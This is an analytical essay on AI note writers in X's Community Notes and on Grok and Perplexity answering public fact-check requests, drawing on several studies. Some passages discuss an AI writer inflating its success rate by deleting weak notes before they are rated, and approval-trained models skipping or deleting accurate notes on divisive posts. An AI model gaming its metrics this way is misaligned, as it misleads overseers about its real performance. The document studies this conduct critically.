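"Unhelpful" means that raters rejected the note, and most notes with fewer than ten ratings don't count. An account with 12 helpful and 2 unhelpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10 percent and can submit 50 notes a day. An account with 22 helpful and 2 unhelpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 20 percent and can submit 500, the maximum. Because doubling the hit rate raises the limit tenfold, an account has a reason to skip posts where it's doubtful that raters would approve a note.

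### More notes, and earlier proposals

The Community Writer wrote 41 percent of the notes proposed on X in June 2026 and 52 percent of those that reached helpful status, while receiving 22 percent of volunteers' ratings. Excluding notes that their writers deleted, the Community Writer's note came first 60 percent of the time on posts where another writer also proposed one. Miller and colleagues also report that human and AI writers together produced 86 percent more helpful notes per day in September 2026 than just before X admitted AI writers a year earlier.

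AI writers probably did not cause all of that growth. In November 2025, X also introduced the scorer that can publish notes with fewer ratings, which would have increased the number of helpful notes even if the number written had stayed the same.

The gain in speed is harder to establish, because proposing a note first helps readers only if people then rate it. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, measured the time from a note's creation to the raters' verdict. The median was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI writers also have to wait for posts to appear in their feeds. In June the median post was about three hours old when it entered the largest feed and ten hours old when it entered the smallest, although one in ten reached the largest feed within nine minutes.

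### Are AI notes better, or are their posts easier?

The R Street Institute studied 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 written by 24 AI accounts. It found that 18.0 percent of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 8.9 percent of the human notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) found that human notes did better. Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and ran it on X for three months, using Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to write. Of its 1,614 notes, 13.1 percent reached helpful status, compared with 18.0 percent of 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

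The two studies compared AI notes with different sets of human notes. People can write a note on any post, including posts so obscure that a note will never collect the ten or so ratings it needs, while AI accounts see only posts that users have already questioned. Li and Bakker found that human notes on posts users had questioned reached helpful status 18.0 percent of the time, the same rate as the AI notes in the R Street study. People, unlike AI accounts, can also submit notes arguing that a post is not misleading. X never displays these notes, which made up 17.6 percent of the human notes in the R Street data. Excluding them raises the human success rate from 8.9 percent to about 10.8 percent.

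Li and Bakker's raw figures are biased against the AI notes. Only 814 of their 1,597 posts had both human and AI notes, and on those posts 66 percent of the human notes came before the AI's. Earlier notes collect more ratings, which helps their scores. The median human note had 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note. Li and Bakker tried to correct for this in two ways, using 108,169 individual ratings.

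| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| All notes: reached helpful status | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes written within an hour of each other: reached helpful status | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Only raters who rated every note on a post: would reach helpful status | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Only raters who rated every note on a post: average helpfulness score | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The percentages in the third row are low because each note keeps only a few of its ratings. Only the first and last of the four differences are statistically significant. When timing is similar, AI notes do about as well as human ones, and when the same people rate both, they slightly prefer the AI's. In 71 percent of direct comparisons the rater gave both notes the same rating, and in the rest the AI note was rated higher 54 percent of the time.

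R Street Institute used another measure, counting only notes on which raters had reached a verdict. Among these, 88.8 percent of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5 percent of human ones. This measure excludes notes that too few people rated, but an AI writer can raise its score by deleting weak notes before they get a verdict, without writing any better.

Both studies found that AI writers too often correct posts that need no correction. In Li and Bakker's data, raters who criticised a note labelled 36.6 percent of AI notes "not needed", compared with 25.7 percent of human notes on the same posts. Many of these posts were jokes, satire or opinion that the AI took literally.

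### Letting volunteers edit the AI's draft

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes. When an experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Volunteers rate the draft and suggest changes, and Grok may then rewrite it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes, on 10,600 posts, up to early May. Final versions scored higher than first drafts, and suggestions that disputed the draft's main claim were among those that helped most.

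But only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 percent of those written by people alone. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Each rewrite counts as a new note and has to collect its own ratings, and only 41 percent of the people who rated a first version also rated the second.

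The posts with collaborative notes were also different. More than three quarters had no other proposed note, perhaps because they were harder to check or fewer people saw them. The low success rate therefore doesn't prove that editing together produces worse notes. Successful collaborative notes usually widened coverage, since 66 percent of the posts with a helpful one had no other helpful note.

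Another approach is to merge notes that people have already written. Supernotes, a research system from 2025, uses a language model to combine the proposed notes on a post into one and another model to predict how helpful raters would find the result. According to Laprevotte, its designers had found that 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note never display one. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) report in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* that participants in a small experiment rated the merged notes as more helpful than the best existing note. But recruited participants may be more generous or more attentive than volunteers on X. Merging could also save volunteers time by giving them one note to rate instead of several.

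### How much spread could AI-written notes prevent?

Before AI began writing notes, notes would have reduced total reposts of misleading posts by about 2.3 percent. This estimate multiplies illustrative values for the share of misleading posts that received a note, the share of their reposts still to come when the note appeared, and the reduction in those later reposts.

If 86 percent more helpful notes meant 86 percent more coverage, coverage would rise from 15 to about 28 percent. This assumes that there are no more misleading posts than before and that the additional notes are on posts with as many reposts as other noted posts. The second assumption is at least plausible, because the Community Writer wrote 52 percent of helpful notes and these got 55 percent of the views. Its average helpful note therefore got about 13 percent more views than the average helpful note from anyone else.

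My estimate of the delay is more of a guess. If a post takes three hours to reach the AI and volunteers take another five or six to approve the note, the note would appear nine or ten hours after the post, including X's short hold. Before AI writers, the median delays were 14 to 18 hours. Noted posts get half of their first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours, so perhaps 40 percent of those reposts would come after the note appears.

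| | Coverage | Still to come | Reduction after display | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI writers | 15% | 30% | 50% | 2.3% |
| More notes, same delay | 28% | 30% | 50% | 4.2% |
| More notes, shorter delay | 28% | 40% | 50% | 5.6% |
| Shorter delay, but the extra notes are mostly on smaller posts | 20% | 40% | 50% | 4.0% |
| More notes, and raters decide within about an hour | 28% | 70% | 50% | 9.8% |

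On these assumptions, AI writers roughly double the effect of Community Notes, but about 95 percent of the reposts still happen. To prevent many more reposts, notes would have to get through rating faster.

No one has measured how much AI-written notes reduce a post's spread once they are displayed. The estimates of 46 to 61 percent all come from notes that people wrote before X admitted AI writers, and R Street Institute had no engagement data to produce a new estimate. Readers might well respond to AI-written notes the same way, since X identifies them as AI-written only on the rating form and on the note's detail page, which most readers probably never open. But Li and Bakker's AI notes were a third longer than the human ones and, by a standard readability formula, required about two and a half more years of schooling to read. X could settle the question by withholding a random sample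 of approved notes for a few hours, much as Twitter did in its internal test in 2021.

### Raters' time

If volunteers already have more notes than they can rate, additional notes might only lengthen the queue. Renée DiResta, who studies online rumours, writes in *Briefing* (2026) that the share of notes still needing more ratings has been fairly stable for three years. According to Miller and colleagues, 54 percent of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, so they have practically no chance of appearing.

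Miller and colleagues answer that the Community Writer saves raters' time by filtering its drafts and deleting its failed notes. If it produces 52 percent of helpful notes from 22 percent of ratings, it uses about a quarter as many ratings per helpful note as all other writers combined. R Street Institute found a similar advantage for AI writers in general, which used 304 ratings per helpful note, compared with 908 for people. Some of this advantage comes from the choice of posts, but it still saves volunteers time.

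AI writers waste some of that time too. The R Street Institute counted 277,282 ratings that dismissed an AI note as unnecessary, and estimates they took volunteers about 6,900 hours. It suggests sending raters first to notes from writers with good records, and calculates that 6,193 of 7,040 neglected AI notes would then succeed. That is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that unrated notes are as good as rated ones.

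R Street Institute also proposes AI raters whose votes would count for less than a person's. These raters could shorten the wait more than any improvement in writing, but people would no longer be the only ones deciding which notes appear.

Neither proposal helps when volunteers have seen a note and disagree about it. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. DiResta (2026) reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that none of the roughly fifty notes correcting this false claim appeared.

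### Writing what raters approve

The Los Angeles case also points to a problem with how the Community Writer learns. X trained CN Grok on what raters had found helpful, and the models that choose posts, filter drafts and delete notes also predict approval. If accurate notes on election fraud keep failing because one side rejects them, a system trained on those results will tend to skip such posts or delete its notes on them early. Its success rate would rise while some of the most widely believed falsehoods went uncorrected.

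One reply to this is that the system also checks evidence directly, through its searches and the screenshot filter, so a draft needs more than a pleasing tone. Another is that training for broad approval may help accurate notes on divisive subjects, because neutral wording gives the other side less to object to. In the R Street data, 15.8 percent of AI notes on political subjects reached helpful status, compared with 5.7 percent of human ones, though part of that gap may be because the AI notes addressed easier posts.

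The ratings offer little evidence that AI notes are more accurate. On posts with both AI and human notes, Li and Bakker found that raters more often said the AI notes had good sources (58.2 against 51.2 percent) and less often called them argumentative or biased (15.4 against 22.3 percent). But critics called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0 and 22.6 percent). X trained CN Grok on ratings, but Li and Bakker did not train their writer this way, so their results cannot show whether such training makes notes less accurate. Independent fact-checkers would have to assess a random sample of the Community Writer's notes, including those it deleted, to find out.

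The 29 professional fact-checkers whom Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed saw AI's speed as useful, but worried about invented sources and missing local context. Many wanted people to check AI notes before publication. Volunteer raters do catch some mistakes. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes two mistaken AI notes that they did not approve. One assumed that Donald Trump was no longer president, and the other wrongly claimed that MSNBC's footage of a protest in Boston was from 2017. Contributors can see proposed notes, however, and screenshots of the second note spread anyway. Senator Ted Cruz repeated its claim in a post that has since disappeared.

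### Half the notes from one company

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, attributed this to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, after X's engineers had published their paper, DiResta reported that X itself ran most of the operation. In September, six Community Writer accounts wrote more than 90 percent of all AI notes and 55 percent of all helpful notes.

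X set up Community Notes partly so that the company would no longer decide what counts as misinformation. Volunteers can still reject anything the Community Writer proposes, but X's models now choose the post and the argument for many of the notes. A blind spot in Grok could also affect all six accounts at once, whereas a thousand volunteers are unlikely to share one.

Miller and colleagues respond that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as outside developers, with the same quota and scoring. X's Keith Coleman told Indicator that people value AI notes, citing their growing number. DiResta acknowledges the volunteers' role but sees practical advantages for X. Notes often cite other posts on X, which the company's engineers can search for free, while outsiders pay for access. X also forbids developers to train foundation models on its content.

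In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) explains that many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so her AI writer often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats what an election official has already said in public.

The Community Writer seems to dominate because it writes more notes, not better ones. About 9 percent of its notes, including those it deletes, reach helpful status. DiResta says that rate is in line with other leading AI writers and below some of the most prolific people. Few outsiders could afford to produce 240,000 drafts in a month.

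### Are human writers leaving?

The R Street Institute concluded that AI writers were adding to human work rather than replacing it, because people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month through March 2026. By then, AI accounts wrote only about 13 percent of new notes.

More recent figures suggest that AI notes are replacing some written by people. If there were 100 helpful notes a day before AI writers, practically all of them by people, an 86 percent increase would bring the total to 186. If the Community Writer's accounts wrote 55 percent of these, or about 102, everyone else wrote about 84, and some of those came from other AI writers. Helpful notes by people would then have fallen by at least about a sixth.

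This may be harmless if volunteers have stopped writing notes only where an AI has already written one. On 42 percent of posts with helpful notes, no person proposed a note. Miller and colleagues favour the explanation that people saw the AI's note, found it good enough and moved on.

Competition from AI matters more if it leads people to stop contributing altogether. Laprevotte cites research showing that people whose first note gets published are far more likely to write another, and newcomers now have to compete with AI accounts that usually propose a note first. In June, 30 percent of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal. Miller and colleagues say that human notes often do best on fast-moving subjects and those that need a feel for context. Coverage of posts on these subjects would therefore suffer most if volunteers left.

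## What happens when users ask a chatbot to check a post in public?

Since March 2025, X users who doubt a post have been able to ask Grok, X's own assistant, without waiting for volunteers to write and rate a note. They tag Grok in a reply, often with the words "is this true?", and it posts an answer beneath the question. The AI search company Perplexity has an account on X that works the same way.

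A single model decides what to answer, and the answer appears quickly, without anyone rating it first. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a median response time of 2.68 minutes in spring 2025, and *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found 59 seconds in early 2026. But readers see the answer only if they open the post and scroll through the replies, whereas a note appears directly under the post. Each request also gets a new answer, so one post can collect hundreds of answers, which may contradict each other.

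### Who asks, and about whose posts

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, set out to collect every English-language fact-check request that X users made to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. Their total has changed between versions of the paper. It was almost 1.4 million in the version Indicator described in January 2026 and 1,671,841 in the February version. Wack and Warren cite 1,555,275 from the September version, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*.

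Even the highest count of requests leaves out most languages. In a sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first three months on X, Bobek and colleagues found that only 48.9 percent of prompts were in English. On the other hand, some queries are not real requests, since people sometimes tag Grok just to mock a post's author. Wack and Warren had a language model classify 47,899 queries from January and February 2026, and it labelled 24.4 percent as rhetorical or as containing no question.

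Checking claims is also a fairly small part of what people do with these accounts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that it made up 7.6 percent of interactions. Bobek and colleagues, who covered all languages and used a model to label each user's intent, found 17.8 percent. In their sample, 76.8 percent of users asked Grok something only once.

People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true for Perplexity. Members of both parties more often ask about posts by Republicans. Both chatbots are more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, which matches earlier results from professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters. Grok judged about half of the posts in Wack and Warren's data true when it gave a clear verdict, so a request for a fact-check doesn't mean that the post is false.

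### Do the answers match a fact-checker's?

Renault, Mosleh and Rand had human fact-checkers rate a sample of the queried posts and compared the fact-checkers' ratings with the chatbots' verdicts. The results look quite different in the September version, going by the figures Wack and Warren cite from it.

| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the sample | 100 | 188 |
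| Grok agreed with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers agreed with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Difference | 9.5 points | 1.4 points |

A chatbot whose verdicts were indistinguishable from a fact-checker's would agree with fact-checkers only about as often as they agree with one another. Grok's 57.9 percent agreement with fact-checkers therefore does not mean that it is wrong about four posts in ten. In the February version, Grok agreed with fact-checkers clearly less often than they agreed with one another, as did Perplexity, at 57.7 percent. In the September version, Grok is close to the rate among fact-checkers.

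More than half of the narrowing comes from the fact-checkers, who agreed with one another less often on the larger sample, so Grok did not necessarily do better. The September figure is also specifically for Grok-3 and may not describe the public account. In the February version, Grok models that the researchers queried through the developer interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public account did, and about as often as fact-checkers agreed with one another. If the September figure comes from a model queried this way, the answers people get on X could still be worse than a fact-checker's.

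Many of the disagreements between the chatbots are mild. Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6 percent of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6 percent one said true and the other said false. On the remaining third, presumably at least one gave a mixed or uncertain answer. Wack and Warren also had a Perplexity model judge posts on which Grok had already given a clear verdict. When the model could decide, it agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones.

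Readers who want to check the answer themselves often get little information about its sources. Only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's data named a source or included a link, and 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches. Community Notes usually link to their evidence.

### Knowing that the answer comes from Grok

The February version of the paper by Renault, Mosleh and Rand also reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made their beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, and this partisan difference did not appear when they knew the fact-checks were from Perplexity.

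On X, readers always know when a reply comes from Grok because the account's name is on it, while a Community Note carries no such label. Bridging helps people on both sides accept a correction, and some of that acceptance may be lost when the correction comes from an assistant that one side distrusts. The problem could grow if owners alter their assistants' answers. Republicans and Democrats could also consult different assistants under the same post and get opposite verdicts, though the 13.6 percent figure suggests that this would be the exception.

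In an older experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), showing people ChatGPT 3.5's fact-checks of news headlines did not improve their discernment in either belief or sharing, while fact-checks by humans did. The model was far weaker than those behind today's assistants, which may explain why the result differs from Renault, Mosleh and Rand's. Their result also concerns beliefs, and what people believe differs enough from what they share that the improvement may not carry over to reposts.

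### Breaking news

People most want answers when a war or an attack has just begun, which is when a chatbot can find the least information. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, examined about 130,000 posts that Grok wrote about the conflict between 12 and 15 June 2025.

One AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, reached more than 6.8 million views. The person who posted it insisted it was real and challenged people to ask Grok. Grok contradicted the claim, but users kept asking, and it answered 312 of 353 requests. Its answers varied widely, sometimes within the same minute. Some called the video fake, some blamed a Houthi missile for the damage, and others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31 percent of Grok's answers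 confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport.

Grok started citing the note about a minute after it appeared, and its accuracy improved. It used the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although it still called the footage real in some later answers. So in this case much of the improvement depended on volunteers having already written the note.

Accurate news reports did not always lead Grok to the right answer. When users asked about another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN and concluded the footage seemed real. The outlets had reported real events but had not said that this video showed them. Grok did much better on a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it consistently said it could not verify the claim.

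Asking a second assistant is not a reliable safeguard either. During the same war, a false claim spread that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that Grok's and Perplexity's accounts on X had both confirmed it. When NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots about the claim six days after it first appeared, six repeated it.

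Grok kept making such mistakes in 2026. Mantzarlis (2026) writes in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that it had confidently spread false information about the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti and the American strikes on Iran. Mantzarlis advises against trusting it on fast-moving stories and images of conflict, but accepts that it may be right more often than wrong overall and may improve. These positions are compatible because Grok's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy in the first hours of a war.

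Those hours matter a great deal for how far a claim spreads. X had its busiest day ever on 2 March 2026, two days after the war with Iran began, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. X also pays some users based on the views, likes and shares their posts get, which critics say has encouraged people to post fake footage of the war.

The same war provides some evidence in Grok's favour. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok cited Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service, three times on 27 February and 147 times the next day, when the war began. In the first 40 days, Grok cited it 560 times, in 17 languages. Many of these answers concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. Some posts wrongly claimed that genuine footage of the strike came from Afghanistan or Pakistan,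 and Factnameh had traced key footage to the school.

ASL19 has an interest in showing that its work is useful, and citation counts don't show how many of Grok's other answers were wrong. ASL19 acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material. Still, the Minab answers resemble what happened once the airport video had a note. Grok can repeat a correction very quickly, and in many languages, after someone else has made it.

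### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer assistants seem to handle written claims well once a reliable source has addressed them. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had pushed, all of which first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The reporter, Huo Jingnan, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. In January, by contrast, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28 percent of the time.

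Images remain harder for chatbots to check. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported that several chatbots still gave false information about AI-generated pictures and wars. It tested ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models, the newest being Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results may already be out of date for the best assistants.

These tests used different claims, so they cannot show how much the models have improved. A fair comparison would give old and new models the same posts within an hour of publication, before any fact-checker had written about them. Better models may recognise fake images without help, but they cannot look up evidence that nobody has published yet. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact.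 Giving the models selected evidence helped, as the title indicates.

### Few people see the answer

Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. In most cases, hardly anyone except the person who asked seems to have read the reply.

The answer also comes later than the response time suggests, because someone has to ask first. The median request to verify a post came about six hours after the post. By then, posts that later carry a note have typically received half of the reposts they get in their first 36 hours. Notes took longer, with a median delay of 21 hours in the same data, and Grok had usually answered someone before the note appeared.

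Chatbots reach far more posts than notes do. Wack and Warren studied 29,294 posts that at least one user had asked Grok about and found a visible note on only 3.3 percent of them. There were about thirty Grok answers for every post with a visible note. When a post had both, the note typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

The airport video shows how little this coverage may achieve. If each of Grok's 312 answers had the median 44 views, together they had about 13,700, or 0.2 percent of the video's 6.8 million. Replies under such a popular post probably get more views than usual, but even ten times as many would be only 2 percent. About a third of the early answers were also wrong.

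No study appears to have measured how a chatbot's reply changes reposts of the post above it. If 2 percent of readers see a correct reply and it halves their willingness to repost, reposting per reader falls by 1 percent. In the cascade example from the beginning, where each share of a false claim leads to 0.9 others, this would lower 0.9 to 0.891 and the average total from 10 shares to about 9.2. That would be a worthwhile gain, but the estimate assumes that the reply is there from the start, and most of the reposts may happen before anyone asks the chatbot.

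Public requests for a check could also help false posts spread. A wrong answer may reassure people who were hesitating to share a false post. The ranking system that X published in 2023 also counted predicted replies in a post's favour, so hundreds of people asking whether a video is real might help it reach a larger audience.

USAPP (2025), the London School of Economics' blog on American politics, describes the nearest evidence, an experiment in which AI fact-checks reduced Republicans' engagement with misleading posts. An experiment can ensure that participants see the fact-check, but readers on X may miss Grok's answer among the replies. X could measure the effect on its platform by showing the answer directly under the post to a random group of readers and leaving it among the replies for everyone else.

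### Asking Grok instead of arguing

Tagging a chatbot may make challenging a false claim less unpleasant. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections that users wrote themselves with 50 made through Grok. The corrections covered five subjects, including vaccines and election denial. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who wrote their own corrections had received at least one personal attack, compared with none of those who used Grok.

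The contrast is hard to interpret because the two groups were doing different things. Someone who asks Grok whether a claim is true has not yet contradicted anyone, but the study counted such questions as corrections. It also included only corrections that had received at least one reply. Grok's own answer could apparently count as that reply, so some of the 50 may have had no human reply. People who prefer to ask Grok may also be more polite to begin with.

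If the difference is real, it could encourage more people to question posts in public. Randomly assigning users to one method or the other would show whether Grok itself reduces the hostility.

### Does asking Grok replace writing notes?

A user who gets an answer from a chatbot within a minute may see no reason to request a Community Note, let alone write one. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou tested this in a working paper that Indicator describes. They used data from the three months before Grok's arrival to project what participation would have been without it. In the three months afterwards, the numbers of note requests, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the projection.

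Three months is a short time from which to project a trend. They included Meta's announcement in January 2025 that it would copy Community Notes, which may have drawn unusual attention to the programme, so participation could have fallen back even without Grok. Volunteers may also have been getting tired. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that the number of people writing notes each month had levelled off at around 40,000 in the second half of 2024, and Indicator reports signs of fatigue among them. Renault, Mosleh and Rand noticed the same fall in proposed notes after Grok's launch. They suspect that chatbots partly replace notes but say their data do not show cause and effect.

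Bobek and colleagues looked at individual posts instead. After accounting for a post's popularity, subject and other features, they found no significant association between how often people tagged Grok and the post's chances of getting a note request or a helpful note. This is some evidence against the idea that questions to Grok displace notes on the same post. It does not rule out that some volunteers gave up on Community Notes altogether, which would affect all posts.

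A more convincing test would compare groups of users who gained access to Grok at different times, or compare languages in which people use it more with those in which they use it less. It would also have to count helpful notes. According to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, the most prolific 1 percent of authors have written 36 percent of helpful notes since 2024, so losing many occasional contributors might reduce coverage only slightly.

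If Grok does drive volunteers away, its answers could get worse because it would have fewer notes to cite in cases like the airport video. But Zhou and Hou's data end before X began allowing AI note writers in September 2025. A reply asking Grok whether a post is true can now flag that post for AI writers, so asking Grok may now lead to a note instead of replacing one.

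## Do corrections help accurate claims, or only hold back false ones?

Someone who asks Grok whether a post is true could mistakenly believe a false claim or reject a true one. Corrections of false posts help only with the first mistake. A true post that readers wrongly doubt also loses shares, and it regains them only if someone tells readers it is accurate.

Fact-checkers seldom confirm that a claim is accurate. Wack and Warren found that only 8 percent of the verdicts in a database from 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true". The share fell from 13 percent in 2015–2018 to 5 percent in 2022–2024. The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, and 73.7 percent of its verdicts were "true". AI note writers don't confirm posts either. The one that Li and Bakker built could write a correction, decide that no note was needed, or decide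 that it had too little evidence.

### How often do people question something true?

Wack and Warren took a 10 percent random sample of replies on X that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true", which gave them 47,899 queries. They dropped queries about posts that had since disappeared and about posts that were themselves replies, which rarely get notes. This left 36,675 queries about 29,294 posts.

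Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sorted Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. If Grok had answered several people about the same post, its first clear verdict counted. Grok gave a true-or-false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4 percent of them true.

Only 3.3 percent of the questioned posts had a visible Community Note, including 7.0 percent of those Grok judged false and 1.6 percent of those it judged true. Volunteers had also written 2,981 notes classifying posts as not misleading, more than a quarter of all notes on the sample, but X's rules kept those notes hidden.

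The main weakness is that Grok decides what counts as true. Wack and Warren first checked whether Claude had understood Grok's answers. Two people read 100 of them, and when a person and Claude both saw a clear verdict, they agreed at least 95 percent of the time. To check Grok itself, the researchers had a Perplexity model judge the posts behind 600 queries. Where it could decide, it accepted 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and rejected 20.2 percent of its "false" ones. Counting each query separately, Grok's share of "true" verdicts was 46.9 percent. Correcting it with Perplexity's judgments gives

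0.469 × 0.842 + 0.531 × 0.202 = 0.502.

Grok's mistakes in opposite directions largely cancel out, so the overall share can be about right even if many individual verdicts are wrong. But Grok and Perplexity might make the same mistakes, and no human fact-checker assessed the posts.

The missing posts are a smaller problem. They made up 11.5 percent of the original sample, and false posts may be more likely to disappear. If two thirds of the missing posts were false, the share of posts that are true would fall by only about two points. The figure also covers only posts that people question in public, not everything they privately doubt. Still, even if only 40 percent of the posts people ask about were true, a system that only flags falsehoods could not help with a large part of them.

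### Why X hides these notes

X stopped giving "not misleading" notes a rating status in March 2022 because raters often said that the tweet didn't need a note. It resumed scoring them later that year but still uses a filter to keep them from reaching helpful status. Wack and Warren found this filter in X's published code. X says in its documentation that it plans to lift the restriction as it continues to evaluate the quality of the rankings and how useful such notes are.

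The ratings offer only limited support for X's original reason. In 2022, raters who found a "not misleading" note unhelpful gave that reason 11.2 percent of the time, compared with 49.4 percent for "misleading" notes. On the posts people asked Grok about, 60.6 percent of ratings for "not misleading" notes were "helpful", compared with 50.0 percent for "misleading" notes.

Wack and Warren's appendix gives a better reason for caution. Volunteers wrote 1,046 "not misleading" notes on posts Grok judged true and 1,037 on posts it judged false. Raters called the notes on posts judged false "helpful" slightly more often (62.2 against 58.6 percent). Notes calling a post misleading were far better targeted, with 4,238 on posts judged false and 1,674 on posts judged true.

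Many "not misleading" notes probably aren't meant to confirm that a post is accurate. X's form lets note writers mark a post as factually correct, but also as satire or personal opinion. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023) preserves a note whose writer ticked "personal opinion" and argued simply that the post contained nothing misleading. People may often write such notes to oppose a correction, which would explain why so many are on false posts. Bridging would filter out notes that appeal to only one side, but nobody has shown that the remaining notes would be accurate.

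### Doubting true news

People seem to need at least as much help recognising true claims as false ones. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants were good at telling true news from false, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by about a third of a standard deviation. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to increase belief in true news than to reduce belief in false news.

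The false stories in these experiments all came from fact-checkers, so many may have been unusually easy to reject. Pfänder and Altay (2024) also cautioned that people may not use these abilities outside experiments. Asking participants about accuracy could make them more suspicious than they are while scrolling.

Some efforts against misinformation also make people doubt true claims. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong social media posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news about misinformation, then asked them to rate true and false claims. Most of these interventions reduced belief in true claims in the United States and Poland, while the effects in Hong Kong were not significant. American fact-checks that focused on the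 politician behind a false claim reduced belief in false claims about three times as much as in true ones, so participants still got better at telling true claims from false ones. Tips and news coverage did not improve this ability in the United States or Poland. When the Americans were surveyed again a week later, both the benefits and the harm had gone.

### What a label does to posts without one

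Labels can have the opposite side effect. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, argue that if some false headlines carry a warning, readers may assume the rest have passed a check. The researchers asked 1,568 Americans which headlines they would consider sharing on Facebook. One group saw no labels. Another saw "FALSE" stamped on three quarters of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" stamped on three quarters of the true ones.

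| Would consider sharing | False, labelled | False, unlabelled | True, labelled | True, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | 29.8% | – | 40.9% |
| "FALSE" labels only | 16.1% | 36.2% | – | 44.5% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels | 13.7% | 26.9% | 46.0% | 35.2% |

With warnings alone, people became more willing to share unlabeled headlines, both true and false. Pennycook and colleagues calculate that warnings would increase the overall spread of false headlines if fewer than a third of false headlines carried one. Adding "TRUE" labels removed the increase in willingness to share unlabeled headlines, but made people less willing to share true headlines that had no label.

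Averaged over labelled and unlabelled headlines, willingness to share true ones was 43.3 percent with both warnings and confirmations, and 44.5 percent with warnings alone. For false headlines, the averages were 17.0 and 21.1 percent. So adding confirmations widened the gap between true and false headlines by about three points, entirely because people were less willing to share false ones.

These side effects are probably weaker on X. The researchers had told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75 percent of the headlines, so a missing label seemed to suggest approval. X users see notes on very few posts, so they have little reason to read a missing note that way.

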